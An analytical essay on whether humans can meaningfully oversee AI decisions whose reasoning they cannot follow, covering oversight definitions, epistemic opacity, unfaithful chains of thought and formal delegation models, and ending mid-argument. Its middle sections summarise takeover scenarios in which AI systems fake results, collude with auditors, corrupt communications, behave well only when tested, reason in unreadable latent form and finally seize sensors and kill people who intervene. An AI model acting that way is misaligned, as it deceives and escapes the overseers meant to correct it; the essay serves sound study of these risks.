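# Whether humans can stay in the loop when machine reasoning is opaque to them

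## What it means to be in the loop, and what makes reasoning opaque

A human in the loop is a person who must approve a machine's decision before it takes effect. Hospitals, banks, public agencies and armed forces use this arrangement to keep people in charge of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It works only if the person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. AI systems may come to reach good decisions by reasoning that people cannot follow. In one scenario, people would then stop deciding, first in practice and later in name. That scenario depends on assumptions about what the systems pursue, whether anyone can convey their reasons in a usable form, and how institutions respond, as well as on two terms that writers use loosely, "in the loop" and "opaque".

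Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to plan its purchasing. The system's plan for the year is to drop one supplier of surgical gloves, double the stock of an antibiotic, and sign a five-year contract for dialysis machines. The reasons run to 4,000 pages. The hospital orders nothing until its purchasing manager signs, and the suppliers' offers expire on Friday. At two minutes a page, she would need about 133 hours to read the reasons, which is more than three working weeks. Last year's plan saved money and nothing ran out, so she signs.

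### In, on and over the loop

A manager is in the loop if no order goes out without her signature. If the system placed the orders itself while she watched and could cancel any of them, she would be on the loop. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define the difference causally. A person in the loop makes a contribution without which there is no decision, whereas a person on the loop is outside the main causal chain and can prevent or modify its outcome.

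"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, uses it in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* as another name for "on the loop", where a supervisor can take control when the system meets something unexpected. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more distant role, systemic oversight, in which people watch aggregate results over days or weeks and retrain or redesign the system. A hospital board that looks at a year's spending and shortages, and then decides whether to keep the purchasing system, is over the loop in this wider sense. It judges the system by measured outcomes without assessing its reasons. Some decisions have nobody in any of these roles as they are made. The ride-hailing company Grab, one of the PDPC's examples, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute. It concluded that no person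 could review them and that a poor allocation does little harm.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "in the loop" to aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential actions; and to machine learning, where people's responses are used for further training. The manager's signature authorises the plan but does much less to prevent harm, and the hospital probably expects her to do both. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that the phrase now implies a safety that most deployed systems do not have, much as "greenwashing" makes a polluter look cleaner than it is.

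*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), which builds on Baum and Laux, describes a person who must approve every output as a gate in the process, and holds that routine approval provides no oversight. The manager could refuse to sign, so she has some power to correct the outcome, but her role doesn't guarantee that she will ever have grounds to use it.

### Effective and nominal oversight

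Effective oversight requires that the responsible person have evidence she can use, time to weigh it, authority to intervene, and a way to change the outcome. Oversight is nominal when someone is formally responsible but lacks any one of these. The purchasing manager has the authority, and her refusal would stop the orders, but she does not have time to get through the 4,000 pages, so they are not evidence she can use.

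The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, lists practical ways to meet the conditions in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). These include plain-language summaries of the reasoning, a maximum workload for each shift, override buttons within easy reach, and authority to halt the whole system without fear of reprisal.

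Several conditions can fail at once, as they did in Poland's public employment offices. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm there sorted job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Client advisers had the authority to change the category but could seldom make real use of it. According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the advisers had excessive workloads and too little training, the output came in a form that was hard to assess, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

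Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list the requirements differently. Their overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge to see the risk and how to avert it), self-control, and fitting intentions (wanting to reduce the risk). The requirement of causal power rules out what they call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work.

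The condition about intentions adds a requirement beyond formal power and adequate knowledge. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but targets rewarded volume and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS classes this as a failure of intentions because staff had the theoretical power and understanding to override. It could also be classed as a failure of time, since the targets left staff too little time for review. In either case, formal power and adequate knowledge were not enough. They also do not protect a reviewer from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

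Much of this is older than modern AI. In a 1983 passage that the EDPS quotes, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that engineers install an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. The operator cannot follow the computer's steps in real time and can only judge at a more general level whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this kind of checking "an impossible task". With many earlier machines, though, an engineer could work through the rules afterwards.

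### Neural networks and chains of thought

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A network turns its input, such as a paragraph of text, into lists of numbers and passes them through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by stored values called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple fixed function. The last layer yields an output, such as the next fragment of a word. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting billions of them in whatever direction reduces error on its examples. Each step is elementary arithmetic, and anyone with access to the system could record it all. But a model that uses 100 billion weights for each fragment performs roughly 200 billion operations to produce it, and a person checking one operation a second would need more than 6,000 years. Even the complete record would not explain much. Humphreys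 (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, cites the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that someone who could track every molecule in a glass of water would have a mountain of computer tape and would still have to find the turbulence and the temperature in it. Understanding a network similarly requires concepts at a higher level than the weights, and training does not label them.

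Language models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each fragment the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can build on earlier steps much as a person does with notes on paper. The chain of thought is much easier to read than the weights. In a comment on the philosopher Eric Schliesser's essay *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs* (2026), a reader describes testing a safety classifier that passed stories of implied attraction between characters. The chain of thought showed that it passed them because the instruction asked about explicit sex and the stories had none, so the reader knew which instruction to rewrite. A chain of thought is legible if a competent person can follow it, but it is faithful only if it states what actually produced the decision, and it can be legible without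 being faithful. It also does not contain the whole computation, because a model can do intermediate work in its internal numbers without writing it down, which researchers call latent reasoning.

### Where opacity comes from

Humphreys, a philosopher of science, also gave the definition that most of the philosophical discussion starts from. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a particular time if and only if the person does not then know every epistemically relevant element of it, meaning every element that bears on whether its result deserves belief. It is essentially opaque to people if human nature makes it impossible for them ever to know all such elements.

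The definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. The purchasing plan may be opaque to the manager on Friday and much less so to a team of auditors in June. The definition also counts nearly everything complicated as opaque, since hardly anyone knows *all* the relevant elements. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, argues for treating opacity as a matter of degree, and Schliesser asks whether the responsible person can survey the steps in time. For decisions like the manager's, then, reasoning is opaque when she cannot follow its steps well enough in the time available to use them to judge the result.

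Several things could stand in the manager's way, and they have different remedies. In 2016 Jenna Burrell distinguished three forms of opacity, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) summarises as corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and scale and complexity. If the vendor refuses to disclose how the purchasing system works, studying harder will not help the manager, but a contract or a court order might. American courts have used a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk of reoffending, and its documentation suggests that it is closed to outsiders but not too complex to understand. Technical illiteracy is the easiest form to fix, because a manager who cannot read a demand forecast can take a course or hire a statistician.

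The category of scale and complexity combines separate problems for the manager. One is too little time. She could read the 4,000 pages with three more weeks, or several colleagues could divide them up and finish sooner. Extra time helps less when the system keeps changing. Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that developers may retrain a model within weeks, before anyone has finished reviewing the old version. Another problem is too many steps. No deadline extension would be long enough for 6,000 years of arithmetic, and Humphreys says that for most simulations, no human or group of humans can in practice reproduce or understand the computation. People can overcome this problem only if someone finds a shorter description that leaves out nothing important.

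The shorter description may need unfamiliar concepts. For example, the plan might sort suppliers by a pattern that matches no category known to purchasers. Humphreys describes simulations that produce large-scale features scientists can't describe until they invent new descriptions. Training can remove this kind of opacity once somebody understands the concept well enough to teach it. If the concept is too intricate for any human to hold in mind, the opacity is essential. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle as well as in practice. That seems too strong as a claim about permanent limits, because their reasons for calling a system opaque in principle include mathematics that nobody has worked out yet.

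An unfaithful explanation poses a different problem. Suppose the system also supplies a clear 40-page summary. The manager reads it in an afternoon and understands every sentence, but the plan was based on something other than the reasons it gives. Rereading the summary will only make her more confident, and training in purchasing will not reveal the mismatch. She would need a way to test the summary against what the system does, for instance by changing a fact the summary presents as decisive and seeing whether the plan changes. The EDPS warns that coherent explanations can lend legitimacy to a flawed model.

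Opacity does less damage when the person has another way to reach the answer. Wood and Rebera imagine an opaque system that flags an unarmed man as a threat to security staff. The guard doesn't know why, but looks at the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. The purchasing manager has no comparable check, because the case for the five-year contract consists of the reasons she cannot read, and the contract's results will arrive years after she signs.

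### Trusting experts one cannot follow

People routinely rely on reasoning they cannot follow. A patient consents to surgery without being able to check the surgeon's judgment, and a mayor opens a bridge without checking the engineer's calculations. One commenter on Schliesser's essay objected that they had no idea how their refrigerator worked either. Another replied that what matters is whether the relevant experts can reconstruct the causes when a device fails, not whether its user understands it.

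This kind of trust depends on things outside the reasoning. The surgeon has a track record, is liable for negligence, and works among rivals who can give a second opinion. Schliesser adds the institutions that monitor and audit specialists. He thinks managing such ignorance has been part of the art of government since the eighteenth century, so on this view AI systems intensify an old problem.

A track record is the support that transfers most easily to machines. Doboszewski and Elder draw on computational reliabilism, which says that researchers may believe an algorithm's results if it produces trustworthy results most of the time, even if no one understands how it works. They apply this view to images of black holes, and add that astronomers should trust opaque methods only where other methods provide independent checks. That condition is hard to meet, since one good year of hospital purchasing,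 with no epidemic or failed supplier, is weak evidence about a five-year contract.

Liability transfers less well. A surgeon has reason to fear losing a licence. A court can make the vendor or the hospital pay, but the purchasing system has nothing comparable to lose, and the blame may fall on the manager who signed. Gaube and colleagues warn of structures that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. A hospital could also ask a second AI system to act as a rival and criticise the plan. But if developers trained both systems on similar data, they may make the same mistakes, and their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between two surgeons from different schools.

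Computation also differs from divided human work in what an investigator can find afterwards. When specialists divide a large proof among themselves, no one person understands the whole, but somebody has normally understood each part. Humphreys argues that opacity in computation has very different sources, because no human can examine and justify every element of the process. Schliesser points out that crash investigators can reassemble the wreckage and read the flight recorder, whereas large language models have no equivalent recorder, and it may remain unclear which internal states produced a bad output. He allows that future methods may make those internal steps easier to audit.

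So the manager's inability to follow 4,000 pages does not by itself make her signature meaningless, just as a patient's consent is not meaningless because he cannot follow all of his doctor's reasoning. The question is whether people who cannot follow a system's reasons can still learn enough from its results and from independent checks to catch a bad decision in time, and whether their organisations will leave them the power to stop it.

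## How opaque reasoning could push people out, and what the scenario assumes

The worry that people will understand a machine too late to correct it predates modern AI. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener granted that people can probably understand any machine they build eventually, but he saw no reason to think they would do so before it finished its task, or even within a given number of years or generations. One of his examples is a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible. The owner can switch it off at any time, but he may go bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient cannot stand because his muscles, though sound, send back no information about his position.

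Wiener's evidence came from checkers. An IBM program scored possible moves by weighting factors such as pieces won and freedom to move. From time to time it stopped playing and worked out which weights would have better fitted the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that such methods deprive designers and operators of an effective understanding of many of the steps by which a machine reaches its conclusions. He also warned that people who start a process too fast for them to interrupt had better be sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want. *Toward Ethical AIED* (2022), a paper on AI in education, quotes this passage at length.

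Arthur Samuel, who wrote the IBM program, replied in *Science* four months later. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces parts of the reply. Samuel wrote that a machine has no will and that, apart from rare malfunctions, it puts out only what someone has put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified.

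Even if Samuel is right about this, the bottle factory's owner is no safer. He chose the goal of maximum production himself and was ruined by a consequence he did not foresee in time. Samuel's point is also weaker for neural networks than it was for his own program. A network's eventual aims do follow from its training procedure, but the programmer cannot tell from the procedure what they will be. Two decades later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a file dated 1981, Samuel called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and pointed to how much good computers had done. That was a fair verdict on the machines of those years, but it applies less to machines whose actions their makers can't reconstruct.

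### From judging designs to judging reports

Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes a sequence of events in which Wiener's worry comes true. Christiano is an AI safety researcher, and "alignment" is the field's word for getting AI systems to try to do what people want. "Outer" means that the systems in the story try to bring about results that people will judge to be good, which is a natural extension of what their developers trained them for. They have no other, secret goal.

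The scenario begins with a boom in which AI systems run factories and warehouses, design robots, invest money and help armies choose weapons. At first people can follow what is going on. Later, nobody can explain why one robot design is better than another, or how a factory is trading cost against robustness. Investments are justified by strange predictions about the whole economy over the next six months. Because people no longer learn much from looking at a design, developers stop training systems to produce designs that look good and train them on outcomes instead. Everyone else judges by results too. Shareholders get their money, customers like the products, and American cities come through the war games unharmed. The hospital's purchasing manager also judged by results when she signed a plan because last year's had worked.

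In the story, the systems soon start faking results. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the communications to make it look as if all is well. People fix each of these problems. Fraud discovered later counts heavily against the adviser during its training, corrected audits replace false ones, and satellites check on the city. The systems then learn to aim for results that will still look good next year.

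These repairs help, which is why people keep making them. But the adviser learns to avoid anything its client will eventually recognise as fraud, which is the same as avoiding fraud only if people eventually find out. Each new camera or audit lets people detect more, but the training still gives the adviser no reason to be honest about things they will never discover.

Christiano's earlier essay, *What failure looks like* (2019), explains why he expects the gap to grow. Trial and error works well for any goal that someone can measure over a short time. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants has no quick measure, and it requires understanding something about Bob and about society. Christiano also contrasts reducing reported crimes with preventing crime, and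 increasing wealth on paper with increasing control over resources. People already find the measurable goals easier to pursue. Machine learning widens the difference because it can search through a huge number of strategies, including some that improve the measure without improving what it stands for. A police force scored on complaints can suppress complaints. A hospital system scored on shortages could steer doctors towards substitutes early, so that no shortage is recorded.

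By this stage in the 2021 story, many people are frightened. They still understand enough to shut the factories down while experts work out what is happening, but a country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its AI systems can produce good forecasts showing this. Life is also getting better, with beautiful new homes and excellent products. When criminals begin to use untraceable drones, governments respond with surveillance and record-keeping that make attacks traceable again. The public knows only that the attacks have stopped, not how this works, and it judges international treaties in the same way, by the fact that no one is dying. Human chief executives decide how to delegate to AI systems, but their oversight is nominal, and they sound informed because AI assistants supply their talking points.

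The last ability people lose is recognising a true warning. For a while, watchdog systems explain real dangers in terms people can follow, and people act on the warnings. Later, people can't follow the warnings either. Some AI auditors always report that there is no problem. Others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. Investigators learn nothing from either group, because each gives the same answer whether or not there is a danger. They take a factory apart and find components whose purpose they can't identify. Eventually the AI systems seize the sensors and data centres to keep the reports perfect for ever, and they stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

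### Why rival systems do not explain the danger

One reader asked Christiano in the comments why some security system would not collect a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. Christiano agreed that the story's many AI systems, which have different owners, would not all be working together. The marketing systems of McDonald's and Burger King, for example, would constantly compete for customers. But he did not think this rivalry would help, because if the danger could be demonstrated in a way people understood, they would simply train systems to demonstrate it, and no conflict between machines would be necessary. The plan must therefore be one that does not look clearly bad to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. It might depend on interactions among computer systems that no human can work through, or on tiny machines whose behaviour would be too expensive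 to test.

This answer is consistent, but it makes the plan hard to carry out. A whistleblower doesn't need to give a full explanation if it can predict something surprising that people can check, such as which camera will show old footage at noon on Tuesday. If a system got several such predictions right, people would come to believe it even if nobody followed its reasoning. The story's ending therefore requires that preparations on a global scale leave no such evidence for any rival to point to. Christiano called this one of the big ways the story is more pessimistic than his default expectation. Proposals to have AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge depend on the hope that rivals can expose flaws in terms a person can use.

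One reader suggested using AI negotiators to broker an international agreement to stop until people understood the technology better. Christiano replied that this was feasible and might be the easiest way to avoid the failure. Another reader asked why researchers in the story don't use AI to improve alignment. Christiano said that they do, and that it is unclear whether their methods change the main dynamic.

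He noted in the story itself that it makes alignment harder, society more competent at handling AI, and the outcome worse than he expects. He placed it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these points. He was sceptical that society would be so competent and unified, and thought it likely that things would be a mess much earlier, with AI systems openly committing fraud and theft. The story's world goes from "kind of weird" to the end in about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He thought a much slower change would be significantly less scary because people would have time to solve the problems. He also described a variant in which systems have some unrelated goal and behave well in training only to gain power later, and he expected failure to come somewhat earlier in that case. In the comments he added that if people could stay "in the loop" well enough to survive the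 original story, that would be roughly enough to prevent this treachery as well.

A written scenario of this kind can show that its steps don't contradict one another and that each actor has a reason to do what the plot requires, but not how probable the events are. Added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true as written, and Christiano remarked in his 2019 essay that any precise vision of catastrophe will be highly unlikely. The smaller set of assumptions that the story shares with other scenarios can, however, be tested.

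### Other routes to the same place

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) describes a scenario in which people lose control mainly because of competition between firms. Technology companies sell software that can manage a business, and managers find that it can do almost all of their jobs. Firms that automate less fall behind. The most automated firms negotiate faster, so they trade increasingly with each other and form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Board members can't tell whether their firms are serving people or merely appeasing them. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so harm is hard to prove in court. Eventually the firms use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

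Critch, an AI researcher, then retells the story with variations. In one version, the software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. Countries with looser rules then attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries either relax their rules or lose importance. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same result no matter who carries out each step. He compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. On this view, persuading one company to keep its managers in the loop would achieve little, because its rivals would take its place. An agreement that eased the pressure on all of them might achieve more.

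*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people, which may matter more. Labour has received around 60% of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP, so the economy mostly consists of people making things for other people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do this work better and more cheaply, institutions will no longer need people and will lose much of their reason to keep them content.

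Kulveit and colleagues cite a partial precedent in states that live on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. But Norway has remained a democracy through decades of large oil revenues, though it was one before it found the oil. In the government they describe, much as in the hospital, politicians still formally make the decisions but ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and what the existing law is. Any review of the systems' decisions may depend on more AI. They also argue that the obvious remedies can shift the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports people who no longer earn wages, it gains power over citizens whose taxes it no longer needs.

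Opaque reasoning matters less in this account than in Christiano's. It makes AI systems harder to review and regulate, but people would lose much of their leverage even if every AI decision came with a perfectly clear explanation. The account also doesn't require any AI system to scheme, since each can follow its instructions while the economy as a whole drifts away from what people want.

In a third variant, opacity has a specific technical cause. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional American company racing a Chinese rival to automate AI research. To make its systems more capable, the company lets them pass long lists of numbers from one step of their reasoning to the next instead of written text. This is a form of latent reasoning, and the staff cannot read it. They rely on an older system to supervise a newer one, but the older system cannot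 read the newer one's internal language either. When evidence emerges that the newer system is working against them, a committee has to choose between pausing and keeping the company's lead. In one ending, the company continues and people lose control. In the other, it slows down and returns to systems that reason in readable English.

The variants would call for different remedies. An agreement among competitors would directly address the problem in Critch's story, but it would leave much of the problem in *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people also need a source of influence that does not depend on their being useful. In *AI 2027*, the loss of readable reasoning is partly a design choice that a company can reverse if it accepts somewhat worse performance. In Christiano's story, nobody chose opacity, and it might not be reversible.

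### The goal, communication and institution assumptions

The different plots share three assumptions. The goal assumption is that AI systems pursue something that differs from what people want in at least some important decisions whose effects people cannot check in time. The communication assumption is that nobody, even with help from other AI systems, can explain the reasons for such decisions well enough for the responsible people to tell good decisions from bad ones in the time available. The institution assumption is that organisations will let these decisions take effect anyway, and that no law, agreement or internal rule will stop them for long.

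Christiano's story needs the goal assumption to explain why the reports stay good when the facts do not. Without it, people could still lose control of factories and treaties, but the reports would be true and no system would have a motive to seize the cameras. Judging by results would then be reasonable. Evidence against the assumption would have to come from cases where cheating would look better than doing the job properly. Experimenters who know the right answer could give systems decisions in which a bad option looks better to an ordinary reviewer. If systems reliably chose the good option, and kept doing so as they became more capable, the assumption would look weaker. But a system that aims only to look good would also behave well whenever it suspected a test, so the trial has to be indistinguishable from ordinary work. A long record of good results in cases that people *can* check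 doesn't show whether a system aims to do good or only to look good.

The scenario relies on the communication assumption twice, first when people give up on evaluating designs and again when they can no longer tell true warnings from false ones. In the weak form of the assumption, which was Wiener's, people eventually understand the machine, but too late. A delay of six months was enough to ruin his factory owner. In the strong form, the reasons are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, and no amount of time or help would be enough to understand them. The scenario needs only the weak form, at least if the harm is irreversible. If even that is false, the client can see what is wrong with the Ponzi scheme before he invests, and people can still use the watchdogs' warnings.

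A good test would plant flaws in plans too complex for reviewers to check unaided, then see whether AI assistance lets them find the flaws quickly enough for a working organisation. One success would not be enough, because the scenario assumes a widening gap between machine reasoning and what people can follow. Reviewers would have to keep finding flaws as the systems improved, including flaws chosen by another AI system to fool them. Finding an explanation clear would not be evidence that reviewers can check the plan, since a clear explanation can misrepresent the system's actual reasoning.

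These stories rely on the institution assumption to explain why frightened people carry on. If it is false, the hospital takes three more weeks over the plan and loses some of its suppliers' offers, or uses the system only for ideas that its staff can check. People then lose some benefits because of opaque reasoning but aren't displaced. The assumption would be in doubt if organisations under real competitive pressure kept turning down decisions with better measured results, for years, because they couldn't follow the reasons. Grab's unreviewed trip allocations are only weak evidence for the assumption, because so little is at stake in each. A law requiring a person to approve every purchasing plan wouldn't be strong evidence against it, because the manager could comply by signing plans without following the reasoning.

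The three assumptions are not independent, so giving each even odds would not mean a one-in-eight chance that all of them hold. Whether reasons are usable depends on the time available, and competition sets that time. If a rival hospital signs its contracts on Thursday, the manager no longer has until Friday, and a plan that she could have checked with a month's work becomes opaque to her. Pressure on institutions can therefore make the communication assumption true where it would otherwise have been false. The same dependence can also help people, since a rule that gives every reviewer a month relieves both the competitive pressure and the communication problem.

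### Losing the decision to a system with good goals

People can lose their place in the loop even without the goal assumption. Suppose the hospital's system has exactly the same goals as the manager, and 99 of every 100 plans it produces are good. She can't follow its reasoning well enough to tell which one is bad. If she rejects plans more or less at random, on average she blocks 99 good plans for each bad one she stops. An administrator who cares only about patients has good reason to ask her to stop rejecting plans, and then to ask why the hospital waits for her signature at all.

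Christiano and Critch disagreed about how far this could go in the comments on Critch's post. Christiano asked why an automated chief executive with good goals would not tell the board that things were going wrong. Critch replied that by then the board would have told it to stop asking. In his scenario, the system would at first meet the board regularly to check that it was still doing what they wanted. The meetings would slow the company down, so the board would cut them, even if the system warned that its decisions would then fit their wishes less well. Every board would want the others to stop, but they would fail to reach an agreement.

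Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, whereas 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero (about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). The arithmetic is right, but small departures from what people want become fatal in this way only if they compound and nobody corrects them, which is why the cancelled meetings matter so much in his version. Christiano thought that firms could preserve human values with very little loss of efficiency, even over the long run. Critch accepted this for the long run but expected that firms which ignored those values would gain enough of an early advantage to win, and neither had measurements to settle the disagreement.

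Suppose Christiano is right, and people who no longer decide anything go on getting good results. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, the philosopher John Danaher argues that something would still be wrong if the decisions were public ones. By "algocracy" he means a situation in which algorithms structure and limit people's opportunities to take part in decisions and to understand them. Courts, legislatures and public agencies can enforce their rules and judgments by coercion, so their procedures have to be legitimate as well as effective. Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's case against rule by the wise, which accepts that some people may know better than others what should be done but denies that this gives them the right to rule. Danaher argues that, in the same way, good outcomes do not make a machine's decision legitimate if the people subject to it cannot follow the reasoning behind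 it or play a meaningful part in it. He considers opacity at least as serious a problem as secrecy, which had received more attention.

Danaher examines two responses, resistance (keeping opaque algorithms out of public decisions) and accommodation (finding ways for people to live and work with them). He doubts either will succeed without sacrificing other things people value about public decision-making. In the hospital example, resistance means giving up the better plans, while accommodation may leave the manager with only a nominal role.

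One objection is that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads officials to violate duties they owe to the public, such as the duty to let someone contest a decision. On that view, an unintelligible system with a working right of appeal might be acceptable. But an appeal needs grounds, and a person who receives a debt notice has them if she can show that the income figure is wrong. If the notice rests on thousands of pages that neither she nor the appeal officer can follow, she can say only that she disagrees, and the officer can only ask how often the system has been right before.

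## Formal models of deferring and checking

An appeal officer who can find out only how often a system has been right may still have good reason to accept its next decision. In the 1990s, economists worked out when this kind of deference is rational between human bosses and subordinates. Computer scientists have studied an alternative, in which a weak checker tests a strong reasoner's answer without repeating the reasoning. Both kinds of model state their assumptions exactly, so readers can see which ones an opaque system would violate.

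### Why an uninformed boss says yes

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) choose one project from at least three, or none. The projects look alike until investigated. With probability E the principal learns what every project is worth, and with probability e the agent does. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, and a failed investigation reveals nothing. The principal's favourite project would earn her a profit of B. The agent's favourite gives him a private benefit, such as an easier job, and earns her αB on average. In the simplest version, α is the probability that they share a favourite, and if they don't, his earns her nothing.

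Suppose the hospital's purchasing manager is the principal and the purchasing system is the agent. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite. If only the system is informed, she can refuse its plan and get nothing, pick a plan blindly and probably lose money (some of the projects are very bad), or approve and get αB on average. She should therefore approve whenever α is above zero, even if her interests and the system's agree only one time in a hundred. Before she counts the cost of her own work, she can expect

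E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

With B = 100, α = 0.8, e = 0.9 and E = 0.2, this comes to 77.6. If she stopped reading altogether, it would fall only to 72.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Aghion and Tirole explain in a footnote that the principal's formal authority becomes useless here because she never does worse with the agent's favourite project than with no project. If she would instead lose L from a plan on which they disagree, the expected value of approval is αB − (1 − α)L, and she should approve only if α exceeds L/(B + L). That threshold is about 91% when the loss is ten times the gain and 99.9% when it is a thousand times the gain.

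The goal assumption is a claim about α. The manager in the model knows α, but the hospital's manager has to estimate it from earlier plans. Even with a 99% record on glove orders, α could be much lower for five-year contracts.

The same footnote describes a better use of the right to refuse. If one possible project would do real harm, the principal can announce that she will approve nothing until the agent has ruled it out. This works only with what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which she can verify without effort once she has it. Soft information is only a suggestion. Four thousand pages that nobody can follow are soft information. A clause letting the hospital leave the contract after a year is hard information because the manager can read it. She could refuse every plan that lacked such a clause, even if she didn't understand the rest.

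The model also shows why the manager may stop reading the system's plans. An extra unit of E is worth (1 − αe)B to her, which is 28 in the example. If the system improves until it is always informed and α is 0.99, that value falls to 1, so she has good reason to study the plans less. Her formal authority also loses value, because it matters only when both sides are informed and they disagree. If neither side changed its effort, giving up that authority would reduce her expected benefit by E·e·(1 − α)·B, which is 3.6 in the example and zero once she no longer investigates. If waiting for her signature then does the hospital any harm, abolishing her authority is the better choice in the model. People would lose control of the decision in practice and later formally, even though nobody had behaved badly. This conclusion fails if a disagreement can do serious harm, because even an uninformed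 refusal is then worth something.

Overload and urgency make this worse. Aghion and Tirole remark that company directors and outside thesis examiners who get involved only when the documents arrive usually have to approve them. The manager, who has until Friday, is in the same position, and she would have more real authority if she had begun her own inquiries before the plan was finished.

They also model a looser arrangement, with the principal "on the loop", in which the agent starts without permission and she can stop him at a cost. A sensible principal lets a mistake stand whenever stopping it would cost more than the mistake itself, so this supervision protects least where decisions are costly to reverse.

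Whether the agent helps the principal understand also depends on the agent's own interests. In the model, the agent gains from an informed principal when her favourite project would usually suit him. When their interests are far apart, he expects her to overrule him, so he withholds facts that would make her investigation easier. Training can give an AI system a similar incentive if it rewards the system for getting its proposals approved. In that case, the communication assumption would be more likely to hold when the goal assumption does.

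In this model, people either understand a project perfectly or know that they understand nothing, so no one can read only some of the reasons and become confident of the wrong conclusion.

### Giving the last word to a person or to an AI system

Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, add to this model an AI system that works in the principal's interest. It finds her favourite project with probability E, and fatigue does not affect it. The agent is a person with his own interests, such as a lorry driver who wants to drive through a friend's town for lunch. The principal decides whether the AI or the agent makes the final decision.

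When an AI system makes the final decision, a person's effort is less useful to him, so he puts in less. In one version of the model, a person working without AI always finds a good project, and with α = 0.9 the principal gets 0.9B. If she gives the final decision to an AI system that succeeds half the time, the person halves his effort, and she gets 0.5B + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9B, or 0.725B. She is better off with the AI system only if it succeeds more than about 89% of the time.

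Athey and colleagues conclude from this that an organisation may do best with a system that is less reliable than it could be, or with one biased towards choices the staff dislike, because either keeps people alert. They call these "unreliable" and "antagonistic" AI. Once the system is good enough, though, the organisation should let it make the final decision. If E is at least as high as α, this holds however much effort people put in.

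This model assumes a loyal system, except in an extension that allows for bias, so it is of little use for examining the goal assumption. The system in the model also makes no recommendation when it has found nothing. The purchasing system, by contrast, produces a plan every year, and a reviewer has to tell its good plans from bad ones that look much like them.

### When review pays

Suppose a system is right with probability p. A right proposal that goes ahead gains G, a wrong one loses L, and a blocked one yields nothing. A reviewer blocks a share d of the wrong proposals and a share f of the right ones, at a cost of c per proposal. Review saves (1 − p)Ld on average and gives up pGf, so it pays only if

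(1 − p)Ld − pGf > c.

Take a reviewer who blocks half of the wrong proposals and a tenth of the right ones, and let a right proposal gain 1.

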